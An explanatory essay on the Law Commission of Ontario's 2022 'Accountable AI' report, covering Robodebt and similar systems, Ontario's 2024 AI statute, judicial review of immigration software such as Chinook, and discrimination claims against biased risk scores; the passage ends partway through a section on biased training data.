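# The Law Commission of Ontario's "Accountable AI" report (2022): challenging government AI decisions in court

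## What the report is and why it joins regulation to litigation

The Law Commission of Ontario's *Accountable AI* (2022) is a law reform report about how people can hold governments legally accountable for decisions that software makes or helps to make. The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) is an independent agency at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto. It studies the law and recommends changes, but cannot make law itself. Susie Lindsay, its counsel, was the principal author. The LCO released the report on June 16, 2022, with 19 recommendations, most of them for the provincial government.

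The report covers civil and administrative decisions in fields such as public benefits, child protection, education, immigration and regulatory compliance. It leaves out bail, sentencing and policing, which the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) addresses in a separate project on criminal justice, but it recommends that the province create a dedicated framework for them. The LCO counts it as its third major report on AI in the justice system. Preparation included a forum of more than 30 officials, lawyers, technologists and community organizers in December 2019, and workshops with Ontario's digital service in late 2020, where participants worked through a hypothetical system for deciding eligibility for social benefits. The LCO thinks AI could make government decisions faster and more consistent, and it wants governments to settle the legal questions before courts and tribunals have to do so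 one case at a time.

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make an official decision or to assist the person who makes it. It includes both fixed formulas that compute pensions and machine learning models that score families for the risk of child neglect. An official may still make the final decision, but people tend to accept a system's output even when other information contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. A black box system is one in which the people affected, and sometimes even the operators, cannot follow how the data leads to the result. This can happen because the system is complex or because its rule, even a very simple one, is kept secret.

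### Robodebt, MiDAS and SyRI

The LCO points to three foreign systems as lessons for Ontario. Each government reformed or cancelled its system after legal challenges and public criticism.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. The government promoted it as a way to save billions (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*). The software compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the income in their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year, so the scheme averaged each total evenly over the fortnights.

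Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 (the real rules were more complicated). The person earns nothing while on benefits, reports no income and correctly receives the full A$600. The software divides the A$26,000 in the year's tax records by 26 to get A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those without work. At that income, A$900 is above the threshold, so the benefit would fall by A$450. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850, when the person owes nothing.

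Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but not for casual and seasonal workers, who are among the people most likely to move on and off benefits. The LCO's executive summary describes all three systems as involving AI, which is a stretch for this one because the calculation was simple arithmetic. The harm came from a false assumption that the government applied to hundreds of thousands of people, who then had to find old payslips to disprove it. Australia's Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Its 57 recommendations included a body to monitor automated decisions across government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

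Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre at the University of New South Wales, slightly overstated the problem when it said the scheme had no functional appeals process. Some recipients did appeal, and from 2017 members of Australia's administrative tribunal set aside debts based on averaging. But the government neither appealed those rulings nor changed its method, and the rulings were not published, so each win helped only one person.

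The LCO also states that the Australian government "lost a US $1.7B class action lawsuit". This is wrong about the outcome and probably about the amount. The government settled, and Information Age's *Robodebt was an AI ethics disaster* also calls the result a settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a payment of A$112 million, including legal costs, with no admission of liability. According to the judgment, the government had wrongly asserted about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. The LCO's figure looks like the A$1.76 billion in debts, mislabelled as US dollars (it was then worth about US$1.4 billion). The difference between losing and settling matters for a report on legal accountability because the settlement meant that no court decided whether a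 government must pay damages for running a faulty system. The government had already conceded in 2019, in a separate case brought by Deanna Amato, that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked unemployment insurance claims for fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it compared claimants' records with employers' records and treated mismatches as evidence of dishonesty, although they have many innocent causes. It could then issue a finding of fraud that no official had checked, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. The state agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these automated findings and found no fraud in 93 percent of them.

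SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch system that linked data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It imposed no penalty by itself. Canada's Institute on Governance (IOG, 2023) classifies it as decision support and Robodebt as decision-making. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, and the judges found the system too opaque to verify. The claimants, mostly civil society groups, did not have to prove that SyRI had been wrong about a particular person.

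### The four routes open to an affected person

Ontario has no special court for automated decisions. A person who wants to challenge one starts with whatever internal review or appeal the program offers. For social assistance, that means a reconsideration and then the Social Benefits Tribunal. After that, the person has four routes, all of which existed before automated decisions did.

- Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a government decision was fair and lawful. The Divisional Court, a branch of Ontario's Superior Court of Justice, hears most challenges to provincial and municipal decisions. The Federal Court hears challenges to federal ones, including immigration decisions. The usual remedy is an order that sets the decision aside and sends it back.
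- A human rights application, which alleges discrimination on a ground such as race, age or disability. The Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario hears these, and it can order a respondent to correct a systemic problem as well as compensate the applicant. Complaints about federal bodies go first to the Canadian Human Rights Commission.
- A claim under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects individual rights against governments. The Superior Court hears such claims, people can add them to a judicial review, and many tribunals can decide them too.
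- A civil action for damages, for example in negligence. The Superior Court hears these, apart from smaller claims. A person whose main aim is compensation for money lost would look here.

### Why the LCO ties regulation to individual challenge

The LCO's central argument is that these routes and regulation of the systems themselves each work poorly without the other. It writes that individual rights and systemic governance "complement and support each other".

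The LCO argues that holding government AI accountable requires both regulation and litigation. A court considers a single case, usually after the harm has occurred, and the person who brings it carries a heavy burden of cost and proof. The LCO concludes that individual litigation cannot deal with the systemic problems of government AI, and neither can ethical guidelines or piecemeal legislation. But most proposals for regulating AI do not give people a right to challenge a tool in an individual case. The LCO argues that such rules provide no meaningful accountability unless people can realistically challenge a decision and get a remedy if they win.

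A person who wants to challenge the loss of a benefit first has to learn that software played a part in the decision. She then has to find out what data it used and what it did with them, and finally show a court that the result was unlawful. A public list of systems and a notice in the decision letter would solve the first problem, and impact assessments and audits would provide much of what she needs for the other two. Nye Thomas, the LCO's executive director, said in Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap* that without mandatory disclosure, "we actually don't know how they're being developed". Litigation also supports regulation, because an agency has more reason to do its impact assessment properly if a court can set aside decisions made without one.

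Robodebt fits this argument closely. Individuals won their appeals, but no regulator was responsible for examining what those wins meant for everyone else, and the debt notices kept going out for years. SyRI fits less well, because organized claimants with a strong privacy right ended that system in one lawsuit, with little help from any AI-specific rule. But they could challenge the legislation as a whole. An Ontarian who disputes one benefit decision usually has to identify what went wrong in it, which is hard when information is missing.

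### The right to contest

Some legal scholars propose a "right to contest", a new individual right, set out in law, to challenge a decision because an AI system made it. The LCO declined to recommend one "at this point". It saw too many unresolved legal, technical and operational issues, and it thought regulation and reforms to human rights and administrative law were more urgent. It recommended further study of the idea and of other jurisdictions' experience.

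Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two American law professors, make the case for the right in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They observe that American proposals for governing AI concentrate on systemic rules that apply before deployment. They argue for adding an individual right modelled on due process, the constitutional principle that a government must hear a person before it takes away something important. A hearing can catch errors that a system-wide check misses, and it treats the person as someone entitled to an answer. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already lets people contest certain solely automated decisions.

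Kaminski and Urban also show how much the design of the right matters. A legislature could write it as a precise rule, such as requiring a named official to answer within 30 days, or as a loose standard that calls for suitable safeguards. It could set only the procedure, or also define the grounds on which a person wins. The LCO would have had to make choices like these.

The LCO's caution seems broadly reasonable for government decisions in Ontario, though less so for AI in general. Kaminski and Urban are also concerned with private decisions, such as loans, where a rejected applicant may have no hearing at all. Someone refused a public benefit in Ontario can already seek judicial review. She mostly lacks information and money, which a bare right to contest would not provide. The strongest reply is that a dedicated right could make a quick human review available to people who will never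 go to court. In 2024 the LCO moved some way in this direction by asking the province to require notice to anyone subject to an AI-assisted decision, "including notice of their right to contest it".

### The regulation the LCO proposed

Recommendations 1 to 11 deal with regulation and build on a policy Ontario had already begun. In May 2021, the province consulted the public on a Trustworthy AI Framework with three commitments: no AI in secret, AI use that Ontarians can trust, and AI that serves all Ontarians. In September, Reevely (2021) reported that the responsible minister was due to deliver rules in the fall. In January 2022, the government published a set of "beta" principles for ethical use. The LCO praised this work but questioned its legal status and enforceability, because a principle on a government website gives a court very little to apply.

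The first recommendation is that the province should deploy no high-risk AI or ADM until it has adopted the full framework. Recommendations 2 and 10, which overlap, would put that framework into legislation and regulations. Others would extend it to municipalities, provincial agencies, courts and tribunals, help local bodies comply, and create a separate framework for criminal justice. The rest of the first nine cover transparency, public performance measures, an expert task force and continuing public participation.

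Most of the substance is in recommendation 11, which lists what the regulations should contain:

- baseline requirements for every public sector system, whatever its risk
- disclosure that a system exists, and of a broad range of its data, tools and processes
- mandatory AI registers, meaning public lists of the systems in use
- mandatory and detailed impact assessments, which would also identify high-risk and prohibited systems
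- explicit compliance with the Charter, human rights legislation and administrative law
- duties to measure, correct and monitor bias
- data standards
- access to meaningful remedies
- mandatory audits and evaluation
- independent oversight, both of single systems and of government use as a whole

The first item, a baseline for all "AI, ADM and related systems", matters more than its modest wording suggests. It would have covered Robodebt, even though anyone who judges risk by technical sophistication would have considered that project low-risk. The remedies item links regulation to litigation, but it is the vaguest on the list. It does not specify what a person should receive when an agency breaks the rules.

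### What Ontario enacted in 2024

The Ontario government responded with Bill 194, which it introduced in May 2024 and which received royal assent on November 25. The AI provisions are in the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024*, one of the Bill's two schedules.

Section 5 of the Act requires public bodies that use AI to inform the public about the use, adopt an accountability framework, manage risks, follow any set requirements and avoid prohibited uses. Section 6 adds requirements for disclosure and for oversight by an individual. These duties apply only to bodies named by regulation, and only in circumstances specified by regulation. Cabinet also decides by regulation what bodies must tell the public, and may exempt them from doing so. The Act therefore leaves nearly all the rules to later regulations.

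The Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), dated ten days before royal assent, objected to this and offered replacement wording. It complained that the AI part of the Bill was a page and a half long and left the most important decisions to regulations, where legislators and the public would have less say.

| Subject | What the LCO asked for | The Act as passed |
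|---|---|---|
| Bodies covered | All public sector entities that use AI, with police, courts and tribunals named | Only entities named by regulation |
| Public register | Every system listed before deployment | No register; a duty to inform the public, with details left to regulation |
| Notice to the affected person | Notice of AI use and of the right to contest it | Disclosure only where regulations require it |
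| Impact assessment | Mandatory, covering privacy, human rights and procedural fairness | Not mentioned in the AI sections |
| Independent audits | Part of risk management, according to risk category | Not mentioned |
| Oversight | An AI Commissioner who answers to the legislature | No commissioner |
| Preamble | Human rights, procedural fairness and privacy | Privacy only |
| Review of the law | Public review within two years | None |

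The legislature adopted none of these changes. According to Cardy (2025), in *Ontario’s new public sector cybersecurity and AI law now in force*, the only notable amendment exempted the Legislative Assembly from the Act, and the final version did not address the privacy commissioner's concerns either. The LCO's criticism that the Bill excluded AI in criminal justice may go too far, because the Act covers every institution under Ontario's municipal freedom of information statute, including police service boards.

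Sections 12 and 13 of the Act bear more directly on the LCO's central argument than anything in the table. Under section 12, nothing in the Act creates a private law duty of care, so a person cannot base a negligence claim on the Act alone. Under section 13, failure to comply with the Act does not affect the validity of any decision. If a future regulation required an impact assessment and a ministry skipped it, a benefit refusal that relied on the AI system would still stand unless the applicant found some other legal fault in it. The older routes remain open, but the Act adds very little to them. The LCO wanted regulation that litigants could use, but Ontario wrote a statute that largely separates regulation from litigation. Yet the LCO's ten recommendations on the Bill did not ask for the removal of either section.

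The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap. It covers a machine-based system that "infers from the input it receives" to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Dividing a year's income by 26 may not count as inference, so an Ontario version of Robodebt might fall outside the Act altogether unless a regulation adds such systems to the definition.

The Act took effect on January 29, 2025. Its AI sections have not been amended and do not yet bind anyone. In March 2026 the government filed its first two regulations under the Act, one on cyber security and one on school boards' handling of students' data, and both came into force on July 1. Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) noted that no regulation dealt with AI. An entry dated September 9, 2026 in the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust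 Act, 2024* (2026) still describes the Act's benefits as something to expect "if regulations are approved". In April, Urosevic's *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* (2026) reported that Christopher Parsons, research director at the privacy commissioner's office, welcomed the government's effort but called the Act "no more than an empty shell".

Softer rules apply in the meantime. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* guidance page refers readers to a Responsible Use of AI Directive, an internal policy for ministries and provincial agencies. Hospitals, school boards and municipalities can adopt parts of it voluntarily. In January 2026 the province's privacy and human rights commissions issued joint principles for public institutions, which Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026) describes as setting clear expectations for AI from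 design to retirement. The mandatory register, probably the simplest item in recommendation 11, has progressed further at the federal level. In September 2025 the federal government announced plans for a public registry of its own AI systems (Karadeglija, *Federal government to launch public registry for its use of AI*, 2025).

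## Administrative law: notice, reasons and review of automated decisions

Ontario's 2024 Act adds so little that a person who disputes an automated decision will usually depend on judicial review. The court asks whether the agency followed a fair process and whether its decision was reasonable. Judges developed both questions with human officials in mind. The LCO's recommendations 13 and 14 address what fairness and reasonableness should mean when software does part of the work.

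### Fair process and reasonable decisions

The leading case on procedural fairness is *Baker v. Canada* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen with four Canadian-born children, had worked in Canada for years without legal status and asked to stay on humanitarian grounds. An official refused without giving reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the amount of fairness the government owes a person varies with the circumstances, and it gave five factors, which it did not treat as a complete list:

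- the nature of the decision, and how closely the process resembles a court's
- the terms of the statute, including whether it provides an appeal
- how much the decision matters to the person
- what the person could legitimately expect from the government's promises or past practice
- the procedure the agency chose, particularly if the statute left that choice to it

The Court also held that Baker was entitled to reasons and accepted a junior officer's notes as those reasons. A more senior official had made the decision, but the Court set it aside because the notes gave an impression of bias and everyone who plays a significant part in a decision has to be impartial.

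The modern law on reasonableness review comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). The judge starts with the official's reasons and checks that they are coherent and supported by the facts and the law, without asking what she would have decided herself. The more severe the consequences for the person, the more fully the official must explain the decision.

### A benefit refused after a risk score

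Suppose Ruth, a cleaner with several employers, applies to a provincial agency for a rent benefit. Tenants qualify if they earn less than $2,500 a month, and Ruth reports $2,100. Software scores every application from 0 to 100 for the risk that the applicant has misreported her income, and marks scores of 70 or more as high risk. Ruth scores 82. An officer refuses the application in a two-line letter, saying she is "not satisfied" that the reported income is accurate. The program has no appeal, so Ruth goes to court.

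Ruth's first difficulty is notice, because the letter does not mention a score. Fairness normally requires an agency to tell people the case they have to answer, but Canadian courts have not established a general duty to disclose the software behind that case. In recommendation 13, the Law Commission of Ontario asks what should count as notice, and whether people need to know only that a system was used or also what data it relied on, how it weighted the data and whether a human took part. A line on the agency's website about "automated tools" would not tell Ruth that one had flagged her.

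Ruth also needs a chance to respond. If a neighbour had reported her for hiding income, the agency would usually have to tell her the substance of the accusation. A risk score serves much the same purpose as a tip, but the agency may want to keep the model secret so that applicants cannot game it. A score of 82 alone would not give Ruth much to respond to. If she knew that the system had counted her three addresses in one year against her, she could explain that her landlord had sold the building. The LCO asks whether people should take part in automated decisions, and whether agencies should consult them when creating a system. Consultation at that stage would be a departure, because the duty of fairness does not generally apply to broad policy choices. But that is the stage at which someone chose the threshold of 70 and decided to count address changes, long before Ruth applied.

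It is also unclear who made the decision. An officer who is given a power by statute generally cannot delegate it without authority, and she cannot treat a guideline as binding, which lawyers call fettering her discretion. Torkin Manes' *When AI Starts Making Administrative Decisions* lists as unresolved how far a tribunal may delegate to AI and whether the right to reasons requires a human to reach the decision. Ruth's letter has an officer's name on it, but an officer who has ten minutes per file and sees a "high risk" label may simply go along with it.

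The LCO asks in recommendation 14 how to keep a human in the loop while protecting against this automation bias. If officers refuse 990 of every 1,000 high-risk files, that rate alone doesn't show whether they are deferring to the score or the score is very accurate. The agency could find out by hiding the score from some officers and comparing their decisions with those of officers who saw it, on the same files. That evidence would be about the system as a whole, though, and would not normally be in Ruth's file.

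An explainability model estimates how much each piece of data raised or lowered a system's output. For Ruth, it might show a starting score of 30, plus 22 for address changes, 19 for irregular bank deposits and 11 for having several employers. The LCO asks whether such an account, given as reasons for a decision, makes the outcome transparent and intelligible, and whether a system can meet the legal requirement of justification.

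The account explains why Ruth's score is high, but it would not justify the decision, because the legal question is whether she earns less than $2,500 and the account doesn't show that she earns more. A legal reason would be that her bank records show $2,900 in deposits in March. Ruth could answer that $800 of that was her roommate's share of the rent. The account may also be wrong about the score, because many explainability methods only approximate the model they describe. Ruth could still use it as evidence that the agency relied on something irrelevant.

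Ruth would have a good chance of winning under *Vavilov* on the two-line letter alone, because the officer never explained why she disbelieved Ruth. But the usual remedy is a new decision, and the agency could run the same software again and write a better letter. The LCO asks who should be held to the standard of reasonableness. The conventional answer is the official or body with the legal power to decide, so courts would mostly not examine the role of the people who designed the score.

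The last problem is the record, the material the agency sends to the court. If the officer saw the score, Ruth has a strong argument that it belongs in the record. Her argument for including the training data and error rates is weaker, because the officer probably never saw them.

Recommendation 14 calls for government, legal clinics, private lawyers, academics, judges, tribunals and technologists to "come together" and consider these problems, including how to hear such challenges fairly and at reasonable cost, but it does not resolve them. This was reasonable in 2022, before courts had said much, but it gave the province very little to enact.

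### The federal and Ontario directives

Recommendation 13 is more concrete. It asks Ontario to adopt a counterpart to the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy issued in 2019 that binds most federal departments. A department planning a system answers about 60 questions in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Regulating AI* (2021) examined the Directive in its early form, which set these requirements:

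| Level | Expected impact | Peer review | Human role | Explanation of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Not required | System may decide alone | General explanation of common results |
| II | Moderate | At least one expert | System may decide alone | On request |
| III | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | With the refusal |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | With the refusal |

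At every level, departments also had to check their data, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision. If the system used in Ruth's case were federal and fell in level III, she would get an explanation with her letter, which would help her a great deal. The requirement for a human decision-maker would help her less, because her case already had one.

The LCO praised the Directive for building fairness into the design of systems, but it found large gaps. The Directive exempted national security and apparently did not reach criminal justice. It covered only decisions about clients of external services, so it excluded tools that shaped policy. It also relied on a distinction, which is difficult to draw, between software that helps make a decision and software that only displays information. The LCO insisted that data-matching and scoring tools help make decisions and should be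 regulated, which would include Ruth's.

The more serious gap is enforcement. *Regulating AI* (Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay, 2021), the summary of the same paper, notes that the Directive permits but does not require external review, and that it tells departments to inform people of their recourse options without creating a legal right to a remedy. It quotes Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who writes that directives "do not create actionable rights for individuals or organizations". This is right, but a directive might still help in court through *Baker*'s fourth factor. A clear public promise of an explanation could give Ruth a legitimate expectation of receiving one, which would entitle her to the explanation but not to the benefit.

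Slaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Making* (2021) reports another criticism, that the Directive does not state a standard of review. I do not think this is much of a flaw.

Under *Vavilov*, courts presume that they should review administrative decisions for reasonableness. Only a statute or a few recognized exceptions can displace that presumption, so an internal policy cannot change the standard of review.

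The federal government amended the Directive in 2023 to cover internal services, which closed one of the gaps the LCO had identified. The amendments also specified what an explanation must contain, including the main factors behind the decision, and kept the four impact levels.

Ontario's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, which took effect on December 1, 2024, requires ministries and provincial agencies to manage the risks of AI and disclose its use. It does much of what the LCO proposed in recommendation 13 in form, but matches it less closely in substance. The Ontario policy covers AI use in general, whereas the federal one centres on decisions about individuals. Ontario's general duties don't establish whether Ruth's letter has to mention her score or what reasons the officer has to write, which are the questions the LCO most wanted a directive to settle.

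### Federal Court challenges to immigration software

Most of the Canadian rulings so far concern Chinook, a tool that the federal immigration department developed in 2018 to handle a growing number of temporary visa and permit applications. It runs in Microsoft Excel and arranges data from the department's main case system in columns. It also gives officers ready-made refusal reasons to adapt. The department maintains that Chinook does not use AI for decision-making and neither makes nor recommends decisions (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*).

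In *Haghshenas* (2023 FC 464), an officer refused an entrepreneur a work permit. The applicant argued that the use of AI made the process unfair. He also argued, in a passage that BC Injury Law reproduces, that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Brown rejected both arguments. He held that the use of AI was "irrelevant" because an officer had made the decision, and that a contrary ruling "would elevate process over substance", as quoted in CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*.

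That reasoning seems too broad. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, and in *Baker* the Supreme Court set aside a decision because of a subordinate's part in it. The judge also accepted that AI had assembled the officer's input, which is hard to reconcile with the department's description of Chinook.

Later judges have asked for proof that the tool affected the decision. In the Federal Court case *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an applicant who had also been refused a work permit argued that Chinook undermined fairness by extracting data and generating notes quickly. Justice Ahmed found no evidence that the tool had made the officer miss anything important. Applicants did better when they challenged the officers' reasons. In *Safarian* (2023 FC 775), Justice Grammond accepted that officers may use boilerplate, but set aside a study permit refusal because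 its reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023 FC 805), he found that an officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan, and warned that a tool that gives officers a truncated view of a file may lead to unreasonable decisions.

The most detailed ruling is the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian, applied for a permit to study for a master's degree in management in Canada. An officer refused the permit because he or she doubted that Mehrara would go home afterwards. Mehrara argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion and that the court's record was incomplete without the officer's working notes, the risk indicators and the Chinook spreadsheet. She also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers had considered all the evidence.

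Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why a detailed study plan made no sense, or why Mehrara had weaker reasons to return if she travelled with her son while her husband stayed in Iran. The judge called the fettering argument speculative and kept the presumption. He compared the working notes to reminders, which the final reasons replace, and found that the spreadsheet only organized information. He could see the error in the reasons without the Chinook material.

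The risk indicators are closer to Ruth's score. A separate program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, searches incoming applications for patterns that past data link to fraud and other problems. A risk assessment officer then decides whether to investigate, and the results can reach the officer who decides the application. Mehrara's file had no risk indicators, so Justice Battista held that they were irrelevant to her case. But he said that the answer might differ where indicators are present, and that the department's daily deletion of everything the software generates "may not reflect best practice". He also stressed that Chinook, in its current form, does not characterize the evidence. A risk score does, so Ruth has a better argument under *Mehrara* than the result of that case suggests.

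Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes two more cases that applicants lost. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024 FC 2081), a woman refused an open work permit pointed out that her relatives had received similar reasons. She argued that the officer had decided too quickly and left the work to Chinook, whose operation was opaque. The court replied that different reasons would have been more troubling, because the family had filed the same supporting documents, and that her account of the software was speculation. In *Pjetracaj* (2025 FC 103), a visitor visa case, the applicant could not show that the officer had used Chinook. The court added that using it raises no issue without "clear evidence" of a problem.

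This standard is hard to meet when the department deletes its Chinook records every day. Mehrara's lawyers did not bring a motion for the records because they thought there was nothing left to produce. Instead they filed a 1,105-page affidavit from a lawyer who studies the technology, and the judge disregarded parts of it as argument rather than evidence. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn how government uses software, and suggests access-to-information requests and new legislation instead.

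The Federal Court's *Dhaliwal v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025) narrowed the fairness argument further. Manmohan Singh Dhaliwal argued that Chinook had denied him a hearing, on the ground that his work permit refusal did not analyze his evidence. Justice Grant held that a failure to weigh evidence concerns the reasonableness of a decision rather than procedural fairness, whatever technology the officer used. In any case, Dhaliwal had submitted no evidence of family ties outside Canada.

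Two rulings from early 2026 bear on automated decisions, although software was not the central issue in either. In *Kamyab* (2026 FC 97), the court rejected a claim of "mass refusal" of entrepreneur permits. It also confirmed that applicants for temporary permits are owed little procedural fairness, as Yazdani (2026) explains in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*. Ruth may lose her housing, so she should be owed more under *Baker*, and the Chinook cases probably understate what she could demand. In *Bista* (2026 FC 128), reported in Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case*, the court held that government lawyers could not supply reasons that a visa officer had left out. By the same logic, an agency should not be able to use an explainability report prepared for the hearing to supply reasons missing from Ruth's two-line letter.

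### Whether judicial review can cope

The LCO reports that scholars disagree about how well administrative law will handle more complex systems, and it sees reasons for both caution and optimism. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, doubts that courts can realistically review these systems. She has argued since 2008 for a new model of "technological due process", which would build transparency, accuracy and participation into them. With Ryan Calo, she writes that agencies that automate "throw away expertise and discretion with both hands". Other scholars expect AI to make decisions more accurate and consistent, reduce backlogs and improve legal accountability.

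The Chinook cases give Citron some support. But Chinook is a fairly simple tool, and the judges mostly decided that they did not need to examine how it worked, so the cases don't show judges trying and failing to understand a complex system. The optimists can point out that software can log every step of a decision, which no human officer does, but this only helps an applicant if the government keeps the logs.

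Scassa points out that the reasons for creating administrative tribunals are quite different from the reasons for automating their decisions. Legislatures often set up tribunals for their expertise or accessibility, whereas agencies tend to automate for speed and cost. The LCO asks whether automation would therefore require rethinking the principles of administrative law, and says that the question was impossible to answer in 2022. *Vavilov* partly answers it, because the Supreme Court based judicial deference mainly on the legislature's choice to give a decision to a particular body, rather than on that body's expertise. Automation alone therefore does not remove the case for deference, but the case is much weaker if the officer the legislature chose only approves an automated score.

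## Human rights and Charter claims against biased systems

Ruth could win a judicial review without anyone finding out whether the risk score treats some groups worse than others. Discrimination law addresses that question directly. Several Chinook applicants lost because courts accepted that an officer, rather than the software, made the decision. That argument does not defeat a discrimination claim, because a score can be discriminatory even if it only influences the outcome.

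Ruth's address changes raised her score. Suppose she moved to Ontario from the Philippines three years ago, and that recent immigrants change addresses more often than other tenants. She could bring a claim under the Ontario Human Rights Code, section 15 of the Charter, or both.

### The test under the Human Rights Code

The Code prohibits discrimination in services, housing, employment, contracts and membership in unions and professional bodies. It binds the provincial government and generally overrides other provincial statutes. The usual test comes from *Moore v. British Columbia* (2012), in which a school district had closed a program that a boy with severe dyslexia needed. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a claimant must prove three things on the balance of probabilities:

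- she has a characteristic that human rights law protects
- she suffered a disadvantage in an area the law covers
- the characteristic was a factor in the disadvantage

Ruth does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, or that her place of origin was the only factor. But proving that it was a factor at all is difficult, because the system counts address changes against everyone. When a neutral rule hurts a protected group more than others, lawyers call it adverse effect discrimination. According to the Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024), no fixed level of statistical disparity proves such an effect, but the pattern must be significant and not the result of chance.

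Two appeal rulings suggest different answers about how much evidence Ruth would need. In *Peel Law Association v. Pieters* (2013), a librarian had asked Black lawyers for identification in a courthouse lounge. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that a tribunal can infer discrimination from fairly little evidence, since the respondent usually knows the real reasons and can explain them. In *Bombardier* (2015), a company refused to train a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan because American authorities had denied him security clearance. The Supreme Court held that general evidence of profiling in the United States did not prove that his origin had affected that particular denial. If the system is a black box, Ruth could be in the pilot's position, knowing that scoring systems often disadvantage immigrants but unable to show that this one did.

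If she proves her case, the burden shifts to the agency to show that it adopted the score in good faith for a purpose connected to its work, and that it could not accommodate people like Ruth without undue hardship. Under the Code, only cost, outside sources of funding, and health and safety can be considered in assessing hardship. If the agency could drop address changes from the model and lose little accuracy, or have an officer read the bank records before looking at the score, its defence would probably fail.

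The Code has a gap for benefit systems because poverty is not a protected ground and receipt of public assistance is protected only in housing. Robodebt mostly harmed people with irregular earnings, so an Ontarian with the same complaint would have to show that income averaging fell harder on a protected group, such as women, young adults or people with disabilities.

### How a Charter claim differs

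The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) says very little about the Charter in the executive summary of *Accountable AI*. It lists explicit Charter compliance among the things regulations should require, but it does not separately analyze Charter claims, and none of its 19 recommendations is about them. The account of section 15 here therefore describes general Canadian law, not an LCO finding.

| | Human Rights Code | Section 15 of the Charter |
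|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Governments and private bodies | Governments only |
| Protected grounds | A fixed list | A list that courts can extend |
| What the claimant proves | A disadvantage in a covered area, with a protected ground as a factor | A distinction based on a protected ground that reinforces, perpetuates or worsens disadvantage |
| The government's defence | The rule is reasonable and genuine, and accommodation would cause undue hardship | The limit on equality is reasonable and justified in a free and democratic society |
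| Where the claim goes | Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, normally within a year | Superior Court, a judicial review, or a tribunal with power to decide Charter questions |
| Remedies | Compensation, and orders to change practices | Striking down a law, or any just and appropriate order, which can include damages |

In *R. v. Sharma* (2022), the Supreme Court stressed that the claimant must show that the law or government action caused or contributed to the unequal effect. Showing that the group was already worse off is not enough. Ruth would have to show that the score adds to immigrants' disadvantage, not just that immigrants have more trouble with housing.

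The Charter's justification test could help a claimant, because governments can justify only limits "prescribed by law". The Supreme Court has accepted binding policies as law for this purpose if they are accessible and precise, which would be hard for a secret scoring threshold to satisfy. However, when courts review a single official's decision, they often use a looser test and ask only whether the official proportionately balanced the right against the statute's aims.

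Ruth's best choice depends on what she wants to change. If a regulation requires the agency to use the score, a court could strike that regulation down under the Charter. If the agency chose to use the score, the Human Rights Tribunal is the more natural venue. People appealing a benefits decision can sometimes raise the Code in that appeal. In *Tranchemontagne* (2006), the Supreme Court held that Ontario's Social Benefits Tribunal had to consider whether a rule denying disability support to people with addictions complied with the Code.

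### How bias gets into a system

The LCO calls biased training data the most common criticism of AI on this subject, often summed up as "bias in, bias out". Suppose that 5 percent of both immigrants and other applicants misreport their income, but investigators have checked 40 percent of immigrants' files and 10 percent of the rest. For every 1,000 people in each group, the agency's records will show 20 cases among immigrants and 5 among other applicants. A model trained on those records will treat traits common among immigrants as signs of dishonesty, even though the two groups are equally honest.

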